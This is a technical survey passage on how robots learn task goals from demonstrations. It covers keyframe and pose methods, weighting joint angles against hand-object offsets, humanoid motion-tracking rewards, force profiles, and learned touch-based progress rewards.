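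The program fits a hidden Markov model to each set of records. This model represents a task as a sequence of hidden stages. Each stage has a bell-shaped distribution over the measurements the robot would make there and a probability of moving to each possible next stage. The model fitted to the hand records is the action model. To act, the robot finds the most likely sequence of stages from start to finish and moves its hand smoothly through the centers of their distributions.

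The model of the object records is the goal model. As the robot performs the task, it measures the object at each keyframe and computes how probable the sequence of measurements is under the goal model. An attempt counts as a success if

log *p*(measurements | goal model) > τ

where the researchers choose the threshold τ. The calculation includes the probability that the task ends at the last stage reached, so a half-finished task does not pass just because it has gone well so far.

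In an earlier test of this approach, eight people taught a robot to close a box and to pour coffee beans into a bowl. Each gave nine demonstrations per skill, six by guiding the robot's arm and three by doing the task with their own hands in front of the camera. The robot then tried each person's version of each skill five times. It closed the box in 23 of 40 attempts and poured the beans in 30 of 40. The goal models classified 36 of the 40 attempts correctly for each skill. Across both skills, they misclassified 6 of the 27 failed attempts and 2 of the 53 successful ones.

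Some people's demonstrations produced a poor action model and a good goal model. One person's action model failed to close the box all five times, and the goal model from the same demonstrations classified all five attempts correctly as failures. There are several reasons for this:

- A teacher may swing the robot's hand at the lid and miss several times before closing it. The recording is then a poor example of the movement, but it still ends with a closed box.
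- People move the arm in many different ways to get the same result. A goal model trained on one person's demonstrations recognized about three quarters of other people's, while action models trained the same way did very poorly.
- Small errors in the hand's position can ruin an attempt. The robot's fingers sometimes caught on the body of the box because the teacher had not shown enough clearance. Such differences hardly affect what the camera sees when a demonstration succeeds.

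Akgun and Thomaz then used goal models to repair bad action models. They moved some of the box-closing keyframes by three centimeters and gave ten bad demonstrations of pouring, so the robot began with no successes at either skill. The robot tried random variations on its movements, kept the ones the goal model labeled successful, and refitted the action model after every five attempts. When nearly all recent attempts had succeeded or nearly all had failed, it tried wider variations, because the researchers expected attempts near the boundary between success and failure to be the most informative. Pouring improved after three or four rounds, and box closing recovered too. The goal models were right 93 percent of the time for box closing and 91 percent for pouring.

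The goal model supplied a yes-or-no reward for this practice, as larger models now do from video, so nobody wrote a reward function. But the researchers deliberately taught good goal models, so the experiment does not show how well a robot would improve with a goal model taught by a beginner. The robot could also improve only if some of the random variations succeeded, and the camera method handled only one object at a time.

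### Which object the teacher meant

A goal model built around a single object cannot learn a rule such as "put the cube on the cylinder of the same color". *Semantic learning from keyframe demonstration using object attribute constraints* (Eindhoven University of Technology, 2024) presents a method that learns such rules by recording the position, color, shape, category and size of every object at each keyframe.

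The program first discards any keyframe at which nothing in the scene has changed. In one task, people recorded three demonstrations with six, four and three keyframes, and the program reduced each to the starting scene, a grasp and a release. It then stores each remaining pose relative to an object, either the one the robot picks up or the one it puts something on or next to.

Next the program compares the objects. If the robot grasped a cube in every demonstration, it must grasp a cube in future. If the colors varied but the cube and cylinder always matched, their colors must match. After seeing red on red, blue on blue and green on green, the robot put a yellow cube on a yellow cylinder. When the only objects were a blue cube and a green cylinder, it found no suitable pair. The robot also learned to sort three objects by size and to pick a piece of fruit according to the fruit next to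 it.

The rules can only use properties and relations that the researchers listed in advance, and they also include coincidences from the demonstrations. In the fruit task, the fruit on the plate was a lemon, a green apple and a red apple. All three were round, so the program required roundness, and it would fail with a banana on the plate. Adding a demonstration with a banana would fix this, if the teacher realized it was necessary.

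This method deliberately discards waypoint poses, the kind that Simon's teachers forgot, and relies on a motion planner to find a collision-free route. That works well when only the end result matters. But if someone is carrying a full cup, the poses that keep it level may not change anything the program records, so it would discard them.

### Poses written by a language model

*SOLVE* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the poses. The model takes camera images as input and writes up to five hand poses at a time, including whether the gripper should be open or closed. A motion planner moves the hand between them in straight lines. The model then uses images of the result to write the next few.

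To check whether a few poses are enough, the researchers compressed 57,534 successful recordings from DROID. They kept the first and last pose and each pose where the gripper opened or closed. Then they repeatedly added the recorded pose farthest from the straight-line path between the kept poses, until every recorded pose lay within two centimeters and ten degrees of that path. A typical grasp or release, recorded as 96 actions, needed only six poses.

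On a real arm, the system succeeded in 75 of 85 attempts across 16 tasks, without being trained for any of them. In two of the tasks, a person first built a six-cup pyramid or a block castle in front of the robot, which then rebuilt it in all ten attempts. On a simulated benchmark, replacing an earlier agent's single steps with sequences of poses raised its average success from 22.9 to 49.5 percent. The gain was largest on tasks where the earlier agent had run out of steps before finishing.

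The system did worse on the two precision tasks, with seven successes in ten attempts. One involved putting pegs into holes with a millimeter of clearance, compared with the two-centimeter tolerance of the compression test.

### Timing, force and the route between poses

In *Keypose or Dense?*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what is lost when a robot learns only poses. They trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations. In each pair, one policy predicted the hand's target at every time step, and the other predicted the pose at the end of the current stage of the task.

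In simulated block stacking, the researchers slowed, paused and rerouted the demonstrations without changing the task. The step-by-step policy's success rate fell from 80.2 to 47.5 percent, while the pose policy's rose from 83.2 to 86.2 percent. The step-by-step policy appeared to copy the delays, so part of the gap came from a time limit. When both policies had twice as long to finish, on a fresh set of scenes, the step-by-step policy succeeded 71 percent of the time and the pose policy 89 percent. With 250 clean demonstrations, the step-by-step policy did slightly better than the pose policy.

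The route mattered much more when the task was to lift a peg upright. The pose policy predicted the right poses but succeeded only 1 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the step-by-step policy. The hand reached its position before the wrist had finished turning, so the gripper came down crooked and jammed against the peg.

On a real drawer, the step-by-step policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the pose policy in 2. The demonstrators had turned the gripper mostly in the last few centimeters before the handle, but the pose policy's controller turned it much earlier, which put the robot in situations that no demonstration covered. When the researchers adjusted the controller's turning and forward speed to resemble the demonstrations, the pose policy succeeded in 11 trials.

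Simon's teachers also had trouble with the missing timing. Some recorded several almost identical poses to make the robot slow down or stop, and several asked for speed commands. Akgun and colleagues responded with a hybrid method, where the teacher says "Go here" to record a pose, or "Like this" and "That's it" to record a stretch of movement. Three people tried it in a pilot study and taught a robot to scoop and pour. Li and colleagues let the language model set how gradually the arm speeds up and brakes, so that the arm can carry liquid gently.

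Force is harder to add because a pose specifies where the hand goes but not how hard it should press. If an arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per meter, a recorded pose one millimeter below the tabletop makes it press with five newtons. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need force or continuous feedback that poses cannot provide.

A recorded pose also doesn't show why the teacher chose it. The teacher may have put the hand there to grasp something, to avoid a vase, or because the position felt comfortable. Simon stored each pose as seven joint angles, so a single recording could not show whether the teacher cared about the position of the whole arm or only that of the hand.

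## Joint angles or hand position: which one matters

A robot can copy both the posture of the arm and the position of the hand from a demonstration if nothing in the scene has moved since, but if the object has moved, it has to choose which matters more. Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2007), in *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, made this choice by comparing repeated demonstrations of the same task.

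### Three records of one movement

The robot was a Fujitsu HOAP-2, a humanoid with 25 joints. The teacher stood behind it and moved both its arms at once, while sensors recorded nine joint angles, eight in the arms and one in the torso. From these the program worked out two more descriptions of the movement, which gave it three in all:

- the joint angles, θ;
- the hand path, *x*, which is the position of each hand in the room;
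- the hand-to-object offset, *y* = *x* − *o*, where *o* is the place where the object started.

Joint angles, the hand's position in the room, and its offset from the object all describe the same motion during a demonstration. If somebody then moves the object, only the offset still leads the hand to it. Some tasks need more than the offset, however. In an example from Calinon and colleagues, a robot picks up a ball and drops it into a basket. The ball lies somewhere new each time and the basket never moves, so the robot needs the offset from the ball for the grasp and the position in the room for the drop.

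### From constancy to a cost

The method assumes that a demonstrator holds steady whatever matters to the task and lets everything else vary. It has five steps.

1. The program compresses each description, keeping the few combinations of coordinates that account for at least 98 percent of the variation. In one task this reduced the nine joint angles to five numbers.
2. It aligns the demonstrations in time with dynamic time warping, as the helicopter program did.
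3. It fits a Gaussian mixture model to each description, and reads off an average and a spread for each of 100 time steps.
4. It uses the object's new position to build a cost for departing from the averages.
5. It solves for the joint movement with the lowest cost, one time step at a time.

The cost is

*H* = (θ − θ̂)ᵀ*W*₁(θ − θ̂) + (*x* − *x̂*)ᵀ*W*₂(*x* − *x̂*) + (*y* − *ŷ*)ᵀ*W*₃(*y* − *ŷ*)

where a hat marks the average at that time step. Each *W* is a matrix of weights, the inverse of the covariance matrix that describes the spread. If the coordinates vary independently, *H* is just the sum of (departure ÷ standard deviation)² over all of them. A departure of one standard deviation then costs 1, whether it is in degrees or centimeters, so the choice of units no longer matters as it did with the pendulum's equal weights. Billard and colleagues call such a cost a metric of imitation, and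 regard it as a way to express the user's intentions in numbers.

The helicopter program also weighted values by their inverse variance, but there the variance measured error. Here the program treats variance as a sign of the teacher's indifference. It can't distinguish indifference from error, because a teacher who aims carefully with a shaky hand produces the same spread as one who doesn't care where the hand goes.

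### Moving the object ten centimeters

Suppose that at the moment of grasping, the standard deviation across the demonstrations is 0.5 centimeters for the hand-to-object offset and 20 degrees for the elbow angle. The weights are 1/0.5² = 4 per square centimeter and 1/20² = 0.0025 per square degree. A 1-centimeter error in the offset therefore carries the same penalty as a 40-degree error at the elbow.

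Somebody now moves the object ten centimeters farther away. If each degree at the elbow moves the hand half a centimeter towards the object, the elbow has to turn 20 degrees past its average to reach it. Turning it by *d* degrees costs

*H* = (*d*/20)² + ((10 − 0.5*d*)/0.5)²

Keeping the elbow at its average angle gives a cost of 400. The cost is lowest, at just under 1, when *d* is 19.95 degrees and the hand stops a quarter of a millimeter short. The robot's motion therefore keeps the offset and almost entirely disregards the demonstrated elbow angle.

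If the spreads are reversed, to 0.5 degrees for the elbow and 20 centimeters for the offset, the same calculation gives a turn of 0.003 degrees. The robot holds its posture and ignores the object, which would be correct if the demonstrator had been waving.

For an arm with many joints, the best change in the joint angles is

Δθ = (*W*₁ + *J*ᵀ(*W*₂ + *W*₃)*J*)⁻¹ (*W*₁*c*₁ + *J*ᵀ*W*₂*c*₂ + *J*ᵀ*W*₃*c*₃)

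This version leaves out the compression and assumes a stationary object. *J* is the Jacobian matrix, which describes how the hand moves when each joint turns slightly. Each *c* is the change that would bring one description exactly to its average. In the elbow example, *J* is 0.5, *c*₁ is 0, *c*₃ is 10 and *W*₂ is 0, and the formula again gives 19.95.

### A chess piece, a bucket and a piece of sugar

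An expert taught the robot three tasks. The first was to pick up a white chess queen and move it two squares forward, and the second was to grasp a bucket with both hands and carry it to a fixed place. The expert demonstrated each of these seven times. The third was to bring a piece of sugar to the robot's mouth, and the expert gave four demonstrations for each hand.

The bucket recordings followed the same pattern as those of the ball and the basket. Between time steps 30 and 50, when the hands took hold of the bucket, the offset barely varied. At the end, the hands' position in the room barely varied, because the expert always put the bucket down in the same spot. The weights therefore shifted from the offset to the room position during the movement, although nobody had programmed the shift.

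For the sugar, the program computed the best movement for each hand and used the hand whose movement had the lower cost. It switched hands at the robot's midline, as a person might.

Calinon and colleagues then moved the objects, sometimes to places that no demonstration had covered. They report that the robot adapted correctly to small changes, but they support this with plots of the hand paths and give no success rates. As they point out, the robot's control system contained no explicit statement of any of these goals, but they had written the hand-to-object offset into the program because they expected it to matter. The program inferred how much each of three candidate descriptions mattered at each moment, rather than discovering the goal from scratch.

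If the hands stayed in one plane in every demonstration, the compressed description also cannot represent an object above that plane.

Joint angles were still useful in these tasks because an arm can usually reach the same hand position in many postures, and the joint-angle term favors one like the demonstrator's. Calinon and colleagues found that the resulting movements looked more natural.

### Constant by accident

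Suppose the demonstrator in the ten-centimeter example never moved the object between demonstrations, as with the coaster. The hand's position in the room and its offset from the object then both varied by only 0.5 centimeters. If we ignore the elbow, the two terms have equal weight but different targets. The best compromise is halfway between them, so the hand closes five centimeters from the object. If the demonstrator had moved the object around enough for the hand's position to vary by eight centimeters, the hand would have stopped only 0.4 millimeters short.

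Calinon and colleagues warn that a naive teacher may repeat a task the same way each time, whereas an expert explores the variations the task allows. Their results all come from demonstrations by an expert.

Demonstrations can also agree by coincidence. If an elbow angle varies with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, two independent demonstrations will land within two degrees of each other about 6 percent of the time, and three will do so about 0.3 percent of the time. These odds are low for one variable, but a program that checks many variables at many time steps has many chances to be misled. More demonstrations soon remove such coincidences.

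With one demonstration the variance is zero, so its inverse is infinite, and every detail of the recording becomes part of the goal.

### Learning from one video

Gao, Tao and colleagues faced this problem in *K-VIL* (2022), where they taught a humanoid robot from videos of people. Their program tracks 300 points on the surface of each moving object, or 21 if the object is a person's hand. It uses the object that moves least as a reference and describes how the others move relative to it.

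When it has several videos, the program looks for points that end up in nearly the same place relative to the reference object. A point whose position barely varies becomes a fixed target, while one that varies only along a line or within a plane may end up anywhere on it. With more than ten videos, the program also checks for curves and curved surfaces. It drops points that vary freely, whereas Calinon's method would have kept them with a small weight. The researchers tuned the thresholds for "nearly the same place" separately for each task.

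A single video provides no variation, so the program fixes the whole final pose of the moving object. It picks the point nearest the reference object, the point farthest from it, and a third point far from both. These three points determine the position and orientation of a rigid object. The robot controls the nearest point five times as stiffly as the second and ten times as stiffly as the third, because the nearest point is usually where the objects touch. Gao and colleagues based these rules on their experience with everyday tasks.

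The table gives the robot's success rates, in percent, by number of videos. A dash means that they did not report a test.

| Task | 1 video | 3 videos | 4 videos | 11 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button on a kettle | 0 | 0 | 90 | – |
| Pulling a tissue from a box | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Pouring from a kettle | 95 | 87 | 94 | 100 |
| Hanging a hat on a rack | 95 | 95 | – | – |
| Holding a stick over a paper roll | 62 | 95 | – | – |

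One video was enough for the hat and kettle tasks, where the robot could reproduce the whole pose. It was useless for the button task, which only requires a fingertip on the button, because the program's goal was to match the person's entire hand pose and the robot could not do that.

Three videos did not help. In all three, a second point on the hand happened to lie close to one line, so the program required the robot to keep it there. In a fourth video the point was away from that line, so the program kept only the requirement on the fingertip. A similar coincidence made the robot turn the kettle the wrong way from some starting positions, so pouring got worse between one video and three.

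The stick example shows how deliberately varying the demonstrations helps. With one video, the program fixed the positions of both ends of the stick, and the robot hit the paper roll when it had to hold a much longer stick. With the three videos, which used sticks of different lengths, the program fixed only the lower tip and let the other end lie anywhere along a line, which works for a stick of any length.

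### When the posture is the goal

In tasks with objects, hand position usually matters more than posture. Calinon and colleagues note that the exact gesture can matter much more in waving, dancing or knocking on a door. Humanoid motion tracking consists largely of such cases, since the robot has to reproduce a recorded human movement from moment to moment without falling over. A program first converts the person's movement into joint angles for the robot. This step, called retargeting, deals with the correspondence problem before any learning starts.

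Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, trained one policy to follow 11,151 such motions on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The policy learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, which took about 25 hours on a single graphics card. At every moment the robot earned a reward for each of eight comparisons with the reference motion:

*r* = *w* exp(−*e*/σ²)

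Here *e* is the squared error averaged over the relevant joints or body parts, *w* is the weight, and σ is the size of error at which the term falls to 37 percent of its maximum.

| Compared with the reference | Weight *w* | Scale σ |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the robot's base | 0.5 | 0.3 m |
| Orientation of the base | 0.5 | 0.4 rad |
| Positions of body parts | 1.0 | 0.3 m |
| Orientations of body parts | 1.0 | 0.4 rad |
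| Velocities of body parts | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s |
| Turning speeds of body parts | 1.0 | 3.14 rad/s |
| Joint angles | 1.0 | 0.3 rad |
| Joint speeds | 0.5 | 2.0 rad/s |

A perfect match earns a reward of 6.5. If every joint is off by 0.3 radians (17 degrees), the joint-angle term drops from 1 to 0.37, and at twice that error it drops to 0.02. Separate penalties discourage hard footfalls, slipping feet, abrupt commands and joints pushed past their limits.

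For small errors, exp(−*e*/σ²) is close to 1 − *e*/σ², so each term works like a term in Calinon's cost, with 1/σ² as the inverse variance. But a reference motion is a single recording with no spread to measure, so the researchers set the tolerances σ themselves. *MimicAll* (2026), a tracking system for several different humanoids, uses a tolerance of 0.25 radians for joint angles and gives them half the weight.

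The policy completed all 1,024 test motions in simulation without a fall. The tracked body parts were 4.4 centimeters from their reference positions on average. The same policy then ran on the real robot, which walked, crouched and danced, and kept its balance when people pushed and dragged it.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also retrained an earlier tracker, TWIST2, on the same motions. It brought the body parts 10 percent closer to their reference positions, but its joint-angle error was 38 percent larger and its body-orientation error 51 percent larger. Anyone who scored only positions would have rated TWIST2 the better imitator.

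A tracking reward can work without joint angles. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) rewarded only the positions, orientations and velocities of selected body parts, and penalized jerky commands, self-collision and joint-limit violations. In simulation, their policies completed all 25 recordings they tried from one collection, most about three minutes long. The real G1 robot performed two cartwheels in a row and jumps with a full turn. Joint angles can be left out because the positions and orientations of enough body parts largely determine them. *UniLab* (2026) describes a similar reward for the same robot, but adds joint-angle terms for climbing to encourage limb coordination.

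Joint angles also have a practical drawback, because a small error at the hip shifts the whole leg. Liao and colleagues trained two versions of another kind of policy, which predicts the robot's upcoming movement. In simulated walks with repeated pushes, the version that predicted body positions succeeded every time, while the one that predicted joint angles succeeded 72 percent of the time.

Motion tracking raises a problem similar to that of the moved object. If a push shifts a dancing robot half a meter sideways, the robot could return to its old place or keep dancing where it is. Liao and colleagues shifted the reference positions of the limbs along with the robot, so it could drift and still keep the style of the movement.

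When a robot jumps onto a platform, its position in the room matters. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking*, rewarded the robot for matching the demonstrated posture at every step, but for matching the demonstrated position only at a few keyframes, such as takeoff and landing. They edited those keyframes by hand to specify longer or higher jumps. With one recorded 20-centimeter jump as the demonstration, the real robot completed five of six jumps at 30 and 40 centimeters. A policy that tracked an edited path at every step completed none, because the edited path was physically implausible.

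Their simulated success rates are less informative. An attempt failed only if the body was more than a meter off on average at a keyframe, so a policy that ignored the edits also scored 86.8 percent. Average distance from the keyframes is a better way to compare the two. It was 9.5 centimeters for the new method and 35 centimeters for the policy that ignored the edits.

Matching a posture well also does not guarantee that the robot can hold it under load. When Amadio and Mingo Hoffman hung four kilograms on the G1's hand, its elbow moved 15.5 degrees. With a second policy, trained with the same reward but with random forces pulling on the hands, the elbow moved only 6.6 degrees. The two policies were almost equally accurate in ordinary tracking.

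## Forces and touch as the goal

Joint angles and hand positions describe where a robot's body is, but not how hard it is pushing. An iron resting on a shirt and an iron pressing the shirt flat are at the same height, with the arm in the same posture. Likewise, squeezing a rigid cube harder does not bring the fingers closer together. A nut caught crookedly on its thread can also look much like one turning properly, although it feels quite different.

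A target position slightly below the ironing board's surface would make the arm press on it, but the force would change with small differences in the board's height.

### A force profile for an iron and a door

Kormushev, Calinon and Caldwell (2011), in *Imitation Learning of Positional and Force Skills Demonstrated via Kinesthetic Teaching*, recorded force as a separate part of the goal. Their seven-joint arm learned a path for its hand and a profile of the force to apply at each moment. One task was ironing, where the iron should press harder when its tip moves forward and more gently on the way back, to avoid wrinkles. The other was opening a door by pushing down hard on a horizontal bar.

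The arm had no force sensor, so the teacher demonstrated each task in two rounds. In the first, the teacher guided the arm by hand, six times for ironing and five for the door, and the program learned the path. In the second, the arm followed that path by itself while the teacher pushed on the handle of a haptic device, a small machine that pushes back like a spring. The robot's hand applied three times the teacher's force. The teacher did this three times for ironing and five times for the door. The program stored path and force on a shared clock, so each push came at the right point in the movement.

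Kormushev and colleagues suggested that a force sensor on the arm would let people demonstrate position and force at the same time. The data for *ForceVLA2* (2026), a policy that commands position and force together, include 1,000 recordings of both, across five tasks.

To perform the task, the arm's controller adds three forces:

*F* = *F*_path + *F*_push + *F*_gravity

The first pulls the hand towards the path like a spring, the second is the learned force profile, and the third cancels the arm's weight. The program sets the spring's stiffness from the spread of the demonstrations, much as Calinon's earlier humanoid program set its weights. The iron's height hardly varied across the demonstrations, so the spring was stiff vertically and soft horizontally.

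A robot's target path and target force can conflict. The researchers tested this by having the arm press on a table with a force that varied around 25 newtons. At the table's usual height, the force followed its target profile closely. When they lowered the table by five centimeters, the hand followed it down but pressed slightly less hard. When they removed the table, the hand stopped in midair, where the upward pull toward the target path balanced the downward force.

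How well this works depends on the spring's stiffness. At 200 newtons per meter, lowering the table by five centimeters leaves 15 of the 25 newtons. At 1,000 newtons per meter, the hand stops 2.5 centimeters below its path and never reaches the table. If a teacher always irons on the same board, the hand's height barely varies between demonstrations, so the robot learns a stiff vertical spring. It may then fail to press on a lower board, even though pressing was the purpose of the lesson. Kormushev and colleagues point out that a teacher can shift the priority towards force by varying the position more between demonstrations.

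The researchers also tried the door task without the force profile. The arm paused at the bar until it had fallen far enough behind its path to push hard, and then rushed through the rest of the movement. With the force profile, it opened the door properly. They give no success rates for either task.

### When the object is heavier

A force profile records the forces that worked for the demonstrated object, and they may not work for another. Suppose a robot moves a block by pressing on it and dragging it along by friction. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, pressing with four newtons can transmit at most two newtons of sideways force. A block that resists with six newtons needs a press of at least twelve, so a robot that repeats the recorded four will slip.

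Murugan, Zhao and Duan (2026), in *Force2Act*, tested their policy on a real arm that tips a block upright against a wall. They demonstrated the task with a 0.116-kilogram block. An earlier method, which learns from demonstrations how stiff the arm should be, succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with that block and 3 of 20 with a 0.418-kilogram one. Their policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with the lighter block and all 20 with the heavier one.

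Their policy plans force in relative units. It divides the measured forces by their recent average, so the demonstrations teach it the direction and timing of a push. It then multiplies the planned push by the current average to get newtons. Between plans, a faster component adjusts the push according to simple laws of contact, such as

*F*_press = *c* · *F*_sideways + *b*

where the program learns *c* and *b* from the demonstrations.

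In simulation, the planning component on its own tipped up blocks of six different weights 80 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a version trained in newtons. The two versions did about equally well at wiping ink off a bottle, at 98 and 100 percent. Wiping needs a set pressure, because too little leaves the ink and too much pushes the bottle away.

Demonstrations alone do not show which kind of goal a task has. If every demonstration uses the same block, a constant push and a push proportional to the load fit the data almost equally well. Murugan and colleagues chose between the two laws with a penalty that favors the proportional one unless the constant one fits clearly better. Without the penalty, the learned laws matched new demonstrations of block tipping more closely, but the robot's success rate fell from 93 to 67 percent.

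### A reward learned from touch

A robot can also use touch to judge its own attempts. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to turn touch recordings into a reward for reinforcement learning. The robot had a two-finger gripper with a touch sensor on each finger. Each sensor mapped how far every point on its soft surface had moved inwards and sideways, which reflected pressure and drag.

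The network takes 16 pairs of these maps, spread evenly over the attempt so far, and predicts what fraction of the task is complete. This kind of prediction, called a progress reward, gives the robot feedback throughout an attempt, whereas a reward for success alone comes only at the end.

Wu and colleagues took the training method from Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, who used it on video. Nobody has to mark the progress by hand, because the program labels the recordings automatically:

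- In a successful recording of *T* samples, sample *t* gets the label *t*/*T*. After 30 of 100 samples, the label is 0.3.
- In a rewound recording, the program plays a successful one up to sample *i* and then backwards for *k* samples. The label falls to (*i* − *k*)/*T*. If the program stops at sample 60 and rewinds by 20, the label rises to 0.6 and falls back to 0.4.
- In a failed recording, every sample gets the label zero.

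Training adjusts the network to make its squared errors as small as possible. If *R̂* is the network's prediction from everything recorded up to that point, the loss is

*L* = Σ_failed *R̂*² + Σ_successful (*R̂* − *t*/*T*)² + Σ_rewound (*R̂* − (*i* − *k*)/*T*)²

A prediction of 0.5 after 30 percent of a successful recording, for example, adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss.

Rewinding videos of successes supplies examples of failure. A video of a robot grasping a cup, played backwards, looks like a robot dropping it. If a network trains only on successes, its labels always rise, and it may reward a failing robot highly. Zhang and colleagues tested how well their network ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at simulated tasks it had not trained on. The correlation with the correct ranking was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without. Using the full method, a real two-armed robot practiced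 five tasks for an hour, with a person telling it when it had succeeded, and raised its average success rate from 12 to 68 percent.

Rewinding probably works less well for touch data than for video. A peg drags on the fingers in one direction when it is pushed into a hole and in the opposite direction when it is pulled out, so the touch readings from a rewound insertion don't match those from a real withdrawal. Wu and colleagues also had real failures to train on, which should help.

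But labeling those failures with zeros changes what the prediction means. Their simulated tasks used 200 successful recordings and 800 failed ones. If the touch data were the same halfway through all 1,000, the label at that point would be 0.5 for the successes and zero for the failures. Ignoring the rewound recordings, the prediction with the smallest squared error would be the average, 0.1. The network's output therefore mixes progress with the chance of success, and it can rise sharply when the touch data start to distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one. That may be more useful for training a robot than a pure estimate of progress.

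### What the touch reward added

The simulated tasks were placing a box, inserting a peg, assembling gears and threading a nut. In each one the robot also had to find and pick up the object first. The recordings came from robot policies at various stages of reinforcement learning, so the method needed policies that could already succeed some of the time. All the recordings for a task had the object in one position. The new policies then trained with objects in other positions, using the combined reward

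*R*_total = *R*_task + α*R*_touch + β*R*_vision

The researchers set α to 0.2 for the box and 0.175 for the other tasks. In the main comparison, they left out the vision reward by setting β to zero. The touch reward raised success at nut threading from 34 to 56 percent and helped in most of the other tasks.

They also tested two simpler alternatives. When the policy received touch data as an input, adding the touch reward still improved learning, so the input alone was not enough. They also tried a handwritten reward, given whenever a touch detector registered a grasp. The robot learned nut threading more slowly with this reward than with the learned one, because the handwritten reward was the same for anything the robot did once it was holding the nut.

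To compare touch with vision, Wu and colleagues trained the *ReWiND* network on video of the same tasks. During a successful gear assembly, the video-based reward rose quickly and leveled off when the hand reached the gear, while the touch reward kept rising until the gears meshed. The fingers and the parts themselves hide most of the contact from a camera.

The video network also worked poorly at new object positions. When it was trained on one position, its reward collapsed at others. When it was trained on several, it scored successes about 0.5 higher than failures at familiar positions but only 0.1 higher at new ones. The touch network worked at new positions after training on just one, because a grasped peg feels much the same anywhere on the table. For the same reason, touch cannot guide the hand to the peg, but vision can. With both rewards, the robot learned faster than with vision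 alone and succeeded at peg insertion substantially more often.

The real-world tests used a small, inexpensive arm. Wu and colleagues recorded 40 successful and 40 failed attempts by remote control to train the touch reward, then another 90 of each, with the objects in different positions, to train the policy. The robot learned through offline reinforcement learning, which works out a policy from a fixed set of scored recordings, so it did no practice of its own. It picked up a cube 37 percent of the time when the only score was a person's labels of success or failure, and 97 percent of the time when the touch reward was added. The touch reward also raised success at picking up a peg by 45 percentage points and at inserting it by 10.

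Some of that gain may have come from having any step-by-step reward at all, since the real-world tests did not include a step-by-step reward based on vision or written by hand. The gain was also small at insertion, the part of the task where touch should matter most.

The touch reward network, trained on recordings of a box, also distinguished successful from failed attempts to pick up and place a can, and it helped a robot learn that task faster. But a can and a box require similar contact. For a different kind of task, the researchers had to collect new touch recordings and train another network.

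### A pattern of contact without a level of force

The program divides each set of touch maps by the largest value in the set before passing them to the network, so doubling every value does not change the network's input. Wu and colleagues did this so that the reward would depend on how contact develops and would carry over to objects that deform the sensors more or less.

Dividing by the maximum also removes the level of force from the goal. In one *ForceWAM* (2026) task, the robot slides its hand along a force scale at a target of 10 newtons, and an attempt fails if the force leaves the range from 5 to 15. After the division, steady slides at 10 and 20 newtons give the network almost the same input. Some trace of the level might remain, since a harder press spreads the contact over more of a soft sensor, but the network has little basis for scoring one level above the other. The 20-newton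 slide could therefore earn a similar reward even though it fails the task.

A handwritten reward can specify a level of contact. *OmniTacTune* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a grasp when the average depth of the imprint on the touch sensor passes a threshold. If the sensor's surface shifts too far, the robot gets a large penalty and has to start again. After 40 to 80 minutes of practice with these and other handwritten terms, the robots' success rates on four tasks rose from 5–40 percent to 85–100 percent. A learned touch reward has no safety limit of this kind, but one could be added.

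The simulated experiments with *TaRL* also relied on a handwritten reward, *R*_task, for reaching, lifting, moving and placing the object. The researchers left out only terms for a stable grasp and precise contact, to see whether the touch reward could replace them. It largely could, but it could not have replaced the rest, because a box set down ten centimeters from its target feels the same as one set down correctly. On the real robot, a person's labels of success and failure provided the information that touch could not.

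### Time as a measure of progress

The label *t*/*T* is accurate only if a successful attempt gets steadily closer to its goal. Suppose a demonstrator catches the thread after 40 seconds of a 100-second recording, spends ten seconds backing the nut off, and starts again. The label rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while the nut comes loose. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) describes this problem in high-precision tasks, where people hesitate and overshoot, so a later moment can be physically farther from success than an earlier one.

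Rewinding does not correct these labels, because the program assigns falling progress only to the parts it reversed. *UR-VC* (2026) instead finds similar moments in different recordings and combines their labels. If most people reach a stage about a third of the way through their recordings, one person's long struggle has less influence on the label for that stage. Long tasks are harder still. *SARM* (2025) reports that the *ReWiND* network's predictions jumped up and down during demonstrations of such tasks, even when the demonstrations went well.

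How the robot receives the reward matters too. Wu and colleagues add the predicted progress itself at every step, so a robot that stalls at 0.9 keeps collecting 0.9α for as long as the attempt lasts. Depending on when attempts end and how much success pays, stalling could be worth more than finishing. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds the discounted change in progress instead:

γ*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ

where *p* is the predicted progress and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a robot stalled at 0.9 gets −0.009 per step. In theory, a reward of this form can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

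### One demonstration and some probing

In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Li and Brock (2026) teach a robot from one kinesthetic demonstration, without a reward function or reinforcement learning. The robot records the task as a sequence of contacts, such as "slide along this surface until the part drops into the hole, then push until it stops".

The program cuts the demonstration into stages wherever the grip, the force or the direction of motion changes. It then assigns each stage to one of four types: moving freely, sliding on a surface, moving along a line, or turning about an axis. The recording of a stage often fits several types. A straight movement across a board could mean that the part was in a groove, or only that the demonstrator happened to move it straight. Force readings may not help, because skilled people touch the surroundings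 as little as possible.

The robot tests the candidates by replaying the movement and, halfway through each stage with contact, pushing in a direction that would distinguish them. If a sideways push meets resistance, the part is in a groove, and if the part moves freely, it is on an open surface. More demonstrations by the same skilled person might never have supplied this information.

In one test, a robot had to push a part into a puzzle board and turn it past a series of internal pins. Li and Brock demonstrated the task on an orange puzzle, then tested the robot on that puzzle and two others with different internal shapes. The robot completed each puzzle in all ten trials because it turned the part until it dropped past the pin, whatever angle that took. A program that replayed the recorded path relative to the board completed the orange puzzle nine times but never completed the other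 two. Four kinds of policy trained on 30 demonstrations completed none of the puzzles.

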